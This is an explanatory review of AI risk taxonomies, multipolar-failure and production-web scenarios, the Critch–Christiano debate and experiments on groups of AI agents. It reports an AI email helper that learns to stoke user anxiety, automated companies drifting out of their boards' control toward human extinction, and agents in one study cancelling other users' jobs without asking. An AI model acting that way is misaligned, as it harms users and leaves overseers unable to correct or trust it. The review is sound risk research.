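**Type 3, worse than expected.** A company with more than a billion users introduces an email helper that drafts complete replies. Many users don't understand its suggestions, so the company has it add a private explanation to each one. When Julia invites a user to a party at 8:00, the helper drafts a friendly acceptance that asks whether 9:00 is all right. In the private explanation, it reminds the user of plans with Kevin until 8:30 and advises against mentioning them because Julia might be jealous or offended.

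The helper learns from whether users send the messages it suggests. Users send them more often when they are nervous, because the helper seems to get them through a tricky situation. It therefore learns to point out more and more ways the other person might get angry. Users begin to keep secrets from each other, and frank messages become so rare that people take offense at them more easily. Years pass before everyone notices the pattern, because the company had measured how much people used the helper but never asked how they felt about their email.

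Nobody designed or wanted this behavior. Critch and Russell propose building such systems to play an *assistance game*, in which the system tries to satisfy the user's preferences but is unsure what they are and must learn them from the user's behavior. A system with this goal has less reason to create problems that only it can solve, or to deceive the user, since deception would make the user's behavior less reliable evidence of their preferences.

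This would only partly fix the email helper. Critch and Russell concede that the simplest assistance games leave out the possibility that technology changes what users want. If the helper has made a user wary of frankness, the user may really prefer guarded messages, and the helper would then be right to produce them. The recipients also have no say, because the game has only two players. A plan to benefit society would need at least four players: the system, its creators, its users and everyone else.

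**Type 4, willful indifference.** A company called X-corp uses a system that automatically tests changes to its product and keeps those that attract users. The system ends up keeping changes that lead users to cause each other problems only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees object, and one arranges an outside audit. The auditors find no fault, because nobody can work out what the testing system is doing and no law requires X-corp to make it intelligible. Critch and Russell want companies to keep records of how they affect their users' well-being, under industry rules as binding as those for food and drugs. Part of the remedy is technical, because auditors also need AI systems that people can understand.

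**Type 5, criminal weaponization.** Criminals could make a delivery drone carry explosives, or alter a therapy program so that it causes trauma. Critch and Russell suggest a defense for software that describes photographs but should refuse to describe people. The developer adds a filter that rejects pictures of people, then scrambles the combined program so thoroughly that a hacker can't remove the filter. Cryptographers have a theoretical basis for such scrambling, called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, but it was too slow to be practical in 2023. Obfuscation would be most useful for software that people run on their own machines, since a company can already keep hackers away from code on its own servers. It wouldn't prevent harmful uses that the filter fails to recognize.

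**Type 6, state weaponization.** Scrambling a program won't stop a state that has strong AI laboratories, so Critch and Russell look for ways to make war less attractive. They propose training AI mediators, starting with a video game. Bob has the controller but doesn't know the goal, and Alice knows the goal but can only send him messages. She is penalized for writing her own messages but not for using an AI mediator's suggestions. The mediator succeeds if it saves her effort and Bob still scores well. In a later version, both players would have goals and the mediator could propose contracts between them. Critch and Russell admit that using AI to prevent wars "may be a long shot", and mediating this game is very far from negotiating a peace treaty.

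### How the two trees compare

Critch and Russell don't list ARCHES among their references, although Critch co-wrote it, both trees begin with the same question, and TASRA borrows its terms for kinds of delegation. The types match closely:

| ARCHES | Closest type in TASRA |
|---|---|
| Uncoordinated development | Type 1 |
| Unrecognized prepotence | Type 2 |
| Unrecognized misalignment | Type 3 |
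| Involuntary deployment | No type of its own, though lab leaks come under Type 2 |
| Voluntary deployment: indifference | Type 4 |
| Voluntary deployment: malice | Types 5 and 6 |
| Voluntary deployment: confusion | No clear match |

TASRA differs most from ARCHES in the outcomes it covers. Its stories for Types 2 to 4 end in unemployment, anxiety and distrust, which would not count in ARCHES. Researchers can look for such harms in products that already exist, but societal harm is harder to define than extinction, because Critch and Russell count harm to individuals as societal when it is "sufficiently widespread" and give no threshold.

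TASRA also divides deliberate harm more finely than ARCHES, with separate types for criminals and states. ARCHES includes deliberate harm only when it comes from MPAI, so its tree would leave out a massacre by a government using drones it could switch off. Critch and Krueger also set aside the danger that AI will help people develop other weapons, such as biological ones.

### Testing the claim of exhaustiveness

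Every harm has a place in the TASRA tree because each question has only two possible answers, but some harms end up in odd places. One example is a delivery drone that criminals load with explosives. The company that created the drone meant no harm, so the case belongs to Type 3 if the company expected drones to change society for the better, and to Type 2 if it expected little impact. Yet Critch and Russell discuss the drone under Type 5, which requires creators who intend harm. They could reply that whoever modifies a drone creates a new technology, but that wouldn't cover a criminal who uses an ordinary product unmodified. The mistake matters because the remedies depend on the type, and checking whether customers benefit from drone deliveries, as for Type 3, would not stop a bomber.

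Type 4 has a similar problem. The AI executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction evidently think their technology poses a substantial risk to society. If one of their systems caused harm that nobody intended, the tree would classify the harm as willful indifference, no matter how much the company had spent on safety.

The questions also depend on a unified group having a single expectation. At X-corp, some employees foresaw the harm but the company carried on, so the answer depends on who counts as "the creators". Critch and Krueger had anticipated this difficulty and suggested that uncoordinated development may be the better description when developers are too poorly coordinated to agree on whether their technology is dangerous.

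### Later taxonomies

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database of 1,725 risks collected from 74 frameworks, including TASRA. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain the database. The paper cites TASRA as an example of a causal framework, which sorts risks by how or why they arise. Domain frameworks instead list particular hazards, such as fraud or loss of privacy. Broad causal categories did not fit these narrower lists, since a cause such as diffusion of responsibility could lead to a market crash, pollution or mass unemployment. Slattery and colleagues therefore made separate taxonomies for causes and hazards.

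They based the taxonomy of causes on Yampolskiy's, which they considered simple and comprehensive, rather than on TASRA. Their revised version records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. All three categories also have an "other" option, but they did not use it for the cause or intent of any risk from TASRA. Their coding therefore does not show when many unconnected people caused a harm together, which is the defining feature of Type 1.

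The taxonomy of hazards lists TASRA's risks under four of its 24 headings: weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. It lists none of them under multi-agent risks, although Critch and Russell give the 2010 stock market crash, in which many companies' trading algorithms interacted, as a real example of Type 1. Only 7% of the frameworks had an entry under that heading, so a reader who looks there for earlier work will find little and miss TASRA.

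In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, note that TASRA has no variable for whether humans are involved in causing a catastrophe, or how many. They also say TASRA does not explicitly consider *omnicide*, the killing of all or almost all humans, though one of its stories may end with humanity perishing.

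In their own tree, Critch and Tsimerman first ask whether the omnicide resulted from an intent to kill. If so, they ask whether a state, another institution, individuals, or AI itself had that intent. The intent need not be to kill everyone. In one scenario, a robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff, hoping to bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails and most people die. Critch and Tsimerman count this as intentional, just as a court may convict someone of murder for killing a bystander instead of the intended victim.

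Critch and Tsimerman's tree includes the case of an AI system that wants to kill people, whereas TASRA would classify that case by what the system's creators had expected. The tree also separates a handful of terrorists from a large company, both of which could belong to TASRA's Type 5. This distinction matters for prevention because police can watch or arrest a few people more easily than confront a company with its own army of robots. Critch and Tsimerman propose no remedies, since these would raise political questions about who should have the power to prevent omnicide.

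### Who is responsible and who is vulnerable

Neither report contains data on whom people hold responsible for these risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the repository's 24 hazards in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers.

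For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated the responsibility and vulnerability of seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5. They gave developers of general-purpose AI a median of 4 or 5 for responsibility for nearly all the risks, and they rated governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly. They rated AI users and affected members of the public most vulnerable, also at 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, but the public's median for responsibility was usually only 2 or 3. Companies that supply computing power and data were rated least vulnerable, usually with a median of 2. The report calls the mismatch between responsibility and vulnerability "a responsibility gap".

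Saeri and colleagues used "responsibility" more broadly than TASRA does, combining an actor's duty to address a risk, its ability to do so, and its part in causing the harm. A regulator can score highly without having built an AI system. The experts also rated types of actor rather than particular organizations. They can agree that developers as a group are responsible even if no single developer is, so the result is compatible with diffusion of responsibility.

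The experts ranked competition between developers among the five most severe risks. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments took no further measures, and a 7% chance if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophic" here means, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. These figures are averages of opinion, but they suggest that the experts considered development races dangerous and thought that something could be done about them.

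Saeri and colleagues doubt that developers will take such precautions voluntarily, because a company that slows down bears the whole burden while the benefit goes to everyone. Air passengers likewise depend on manufacturers and regulators for their safety, but aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability. Saeri and colleagues found that comparable arrangements for AI were "nascent or absent".

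## How many AI systems could cause harm together, and the dispute over it

A *multipolar failure* is a catastrophe that many actors or AI systems produce by interacting, where none of them is dominant or the sole cause. Between 2020 and 2023, Critch and his co-authors described such a failure three times, always as an economy that runs without people and ends up harming them.

### From the machine economy to the production web

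In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger imagine idealistic people setting up autonomous corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient. Others supply raw materials through mining, oil drilling and forestry. If some combination of these corporations could sustain and expand an economy without humans, people would have nothing the corporations needed and could no longer influence them through trade. The machine economy as a whole might then be prepotent. The Human Fragility Argument implies that it would be dangerous by default unless the leading corporations agreed to protect people who had no economic value to them.

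The next year, Critch (2021) developed this into a full story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, with several versions that all end in human extinction. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. In the fastest version, bargaining programs that trade in a new digital currency begin covering the Earth with factories in their second year.

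These versions share what Critch calls a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends towards the same outcome whichever people, companies or machines carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. It may even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one member.

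In the stories, the process is competitive pressure, which eliminates slower ways of producing things, including those that rely on human workers. Correcting or shutting down one company may therefore achieve little, because another will do the same thing. Critch wants researchers to look for ways to reduce the pressure, as well as ways to make each system care about human survival. It is still unclear how strong the pressure is. A later reviewer of the post objected that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist automation.

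Critch also applies the idea to war. In his example, two countries build systems to detect attacks, and each promises to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions and everybody dies, whether a machine or a misinformed officer gives the order. More reliable detectors would make the accident less likely, but it is fatal only because the countries rely on threats of retaliation to deter each other.

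In TASRA, Critch and Russell retell the economic story as the *production web*:

1. Competing firms sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions, and it soon does most of the managers' work. Goods become cheaper, living standards rise in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay.
2. Companies that insist on human workers can't match their competitors' prices. Almost all of them automate fully or close.
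3. Automated companies negotiate faster than people do, so they prefer to deal with one another.
4. Companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing come to supply one another with everything they need. The loop is now closed.
5. People lose their leverage. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and even the boards can't tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs.
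6. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

| | What starts it | What the companies pursue | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHES (2020) | Autonomous corporations set up by idealists | Not specified | Humans lose their trade leverage and probably die out |
| Critch (2021) | Software for managers, engineers or bargaining | Roughly, maximum production | Extinction |
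| TASRA (2023) | Software for managers | A mixture of profit, size, market share and status, copied from human business leaders | A costly shutdown, a war or extinction |

The 2023 ending is less bleak but less clear. Critch and Russell first write that people are unable to stop the companies, then that in the best case people do shut them down, which causes decades of hardship and possibly famine. If a shutdown is possible, the production web is not prepotent as ARCHES defines the word, even if stopping it would be disastrous.

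To make the story more believable, Critch and Russell compare the web to algal blooms, which live on sunlight and seawater and poison swimmers as a side effect. They also compare it to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find hard to regulate. The algae are the better comparison for a closed loop, since oil companies still need workers and customers. But the oil industry does show how hard it can be to restrain companies that everyone depends on.

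### The flash crash and the proposed remedies

Critch and Russell's real-world example of diffusion of responsibility is the 2010 flash crash, in which trading algorithms took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. The crash shows that programs with different owners can together do damage before people have time to react, without any one company being responsible. It doesn't show that such damage is permanent, because people stepped in afterwards and reversed it. The algorithms also didn't form an economy that could do without people. The crash was dangerous because it was fast, whereas harm from the production web builds so gradually that people can't agree when to act.

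Another of their stories involves much less advanced technology. Employers use a free algorithm to estimate whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and the arrests that follow make its predictions more pessimistic. Employers and police both contribute to this cycle, though neither designed it.

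One of the three remedies Critch and Russell propose for this kind of harm is to regulate algorithms as governments regulate food and drugs. No diner would notice a little lead in one meal, but over time it can damage a population's mental health, and regulators can detect it. Inspectors would need a way to classify algorithms, and Critch and Russell suggest something like the Unified Modeling Language, which engineers use to diagram software and the people who work with it. Heavy spending on computing could also trigger an inspection.

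Rules in one place may only move the problem elsewhere, as they did in Critch's version with the banks. Critch and Russell say that privacy laws in the European Union and California may determine where harmful algorithms operate rather than whether they do. They therefore also call for one or more institutions to monitor the combined behavior of algorithms worldwide and check whether humanity could still shut down or redirect this "algorithmic economy". They leave open whether these institutions should report to the public, governments, an international organization or a professional body.

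The remaining proposal is a new technical discipline that would draw on control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory to help the overseers interpret what they saw. Of the proposals, this one suits researchers best. The oversight body is the most important and vaguest part of the plan. Even if it gave warning in time, countries would have to agree to act, which they fail to do in the story.

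### Whether aligned systems could still ruin their owners

Everyone can end up worse off even if every AI system serves its owner. In an example with invented numbers, ten firms each have a different owner. A firm that automates gains 3 for its owner but causes pollution that does 0.5 of harm to each of the ten owners. Automating is therefore worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 to the firm's owner, whatever the other firms do, so a loyal AI adviser would recommend it. But if all ten firms automate, each owner ends up with 3 − (10 × 0.5) = −2, compared with 0 if none had.

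Paul Christiano argued in the comments on Critch's 2021 post that the production web is not a case like this. A firm with aligned AI would also automate, trade with other automated firms and grow quickly, but it would not use its wealth against its shareholders' interests. If food or oxygen ran short, its systems would work as hard to secure them as to build factories. An aligned chief executive would also explain the situation to the board. He therefore thought the story depended on misaligned systems, and he asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine had it.

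Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first, the board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to carry on without them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to agree, partly because of antitrust law. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners happy for the moment while drifting away from what they want is a central example of misalignment.

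The dispute is partly about a word, but Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much it costs a company to look after people. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. He estimated that if investors on average save 99% of their income and one investor saves only 95%, that investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his argument.) Critch agreed that the long-run cost was small, but he worried about an earlier period, when groups that care only about power might gain a series of advantages, each too small to alarm a regulator. Christiano asked for a concrete example of how such groups would outcompete people who also invest but care about human welfare, and Critch's answers did not persuade him.

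Christiano has the better argument about the story as written, because its companies follow opaque objectives that their own boards don't understand, and it is hard to call that successful alignment. The example of the ten firms shows that a version of the story without misalignment is possible, but only if the owners can't make a deal.

Rohin Shah thought the story needed both an alignment failure and a coordination failure, and would stop being plausible if people fixed either. After Critch's interview the year before, Shah had been unsure which problem to recommend to technical researchers. His best guess now was that, other things being equal, additional technical research would do more good on intent alignment. He added that a researcher's own interest in the topic probably matters more than this difference. Critch agreed with that, and said he wanted more people working on cooperation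 but was not asking alignment researchers to quit.

The main disagreement is whether aligned systems would help their owners negotiate a way to avoid disaster. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested in the comments that people could ask their aligned systems to design better ways of cooperating. Carl Shulman, who also studies risks from AI, pointed out that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn those governments' leaders that the leaders themselves were about to die. He expected the leaders to respond as they have to the threat of nuclear war, which they have so far avoided. Critch was less confident. He put at least a 10% probability on humanity dying out this century because two or more cultures race to give up control of their technology, and at most about 3% on a takeover by a single power.

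In the ten-firm example, a deal is worth making even if some firms stay out. If seven firms agree not to automate and three automate anyway, the seven owners get −1.5 each, which is better than −2. But the three outsiders get 1.5 each, so every owner would rather be one of them. An aligned adviser would tell its owner both facts. Better advice makes a deal easier to find, but the owners still need a way to enforce it.

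### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including ARCHES co-author Krueger, extend the argument from companies to culture and the state. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work. The need for human work is easy to overlook because it has always been there. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, most people lose the income that gives businesses a reason to serve them.

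Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might still live on dividends or public payments. They call it "relative disempowerment" when people stay rich while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities are hard to afford. Redistribution depends on the state, which has less reason to listen to its citizens if its revenue comes from taxing AI profits. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion. None of this requires a closed loop of companies, as the production web does. It does require failures in the economy, politics and culture to reinforce one another faster than people can correct them, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely that is.

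A critic guesses in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that such scenarios are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The critic also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they arise. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans lose power. That is a big assumption if the institutions that pay for the progress are breaking down.

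One of the paper's authors, commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, addressed the question that had divided Critch and Christiano. The author was not certain that even fully aligned personal AI representatives would solve collective action problems in people's favor, and said it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder "as everyone gets smarter together". If several small states in an arms race all had superb AI diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it. They might also race to make threats they couldn't take back, or the weaker states might refuse a complicated treaty, fearing it would slowly disempower them.

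### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave in groups. Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), sort the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The production web involves more than one of these, since its companies cooperate well enough to supply one another but their owners can't agree to slow down. The experiments described below test only whether agents that do well alone also do well together. None includes firms that go bankrupt if they are too slow, so they don't test whether competition would push people out of an economy.

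Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With the two least capable models, the gap was 5 points or less. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

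An AI model then read the transcripts to see whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often, which statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. For the recommender, this explanation held consistently for only one model. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write a safety specification.

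Srinivasan and colleagues call this behavior diffusion of responsibility, but they mean something different from TASRA's Type 1. Their agents neglected a shared task, but one company could still be accountable for the whole team. Type 1 involves no such company, and nobody has the authority to appoint a safety lead for the world economy the way an employer can for its agents. The study also covers only Anthropic's models.

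*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to multi/multi delegation because each of its agents works for a different user. It compares such groups with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, in 77 scenarios. In one set, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they couldn't. Larger groups were more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents running on some other models often canceled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. Groups where this happened usually scored higher, so a group can score well even when it treats some users badly.

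These agents could talk, yet they often failed to find compromises that would have helped their users, which is evidence against assuming that loyal AI systems will strike good bargains by default. But many of the failures were easy to fix. At a simulated clinic, where patients' agents compete for appointments, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Agents also often placed group orders or bookings before reading their messages, and a rule that made them read first fixed many of the failed attempts. Lapses like these may disappear as models improve. Paliskara and colleagues did not test whether better models could also settle disputes between companies that profit from breaking an agreement. An economy also couldn't simply copy the coordinator, because an AI system that allocated everyone's resources would be dangerous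 if people couldn't overrule it.

Agents can also fail together because they respond alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching, so these agents served even their own users badly. In the ten-firm example, by contrast, no firm can gain by changing course alone.

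Giving agents different information may help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running on the model Sol averaged 6.00 completions with no extra information, 5.12 when all nine received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different number. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice in every condition.

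Ezaki and colleagues also mixed agents with people, who increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.
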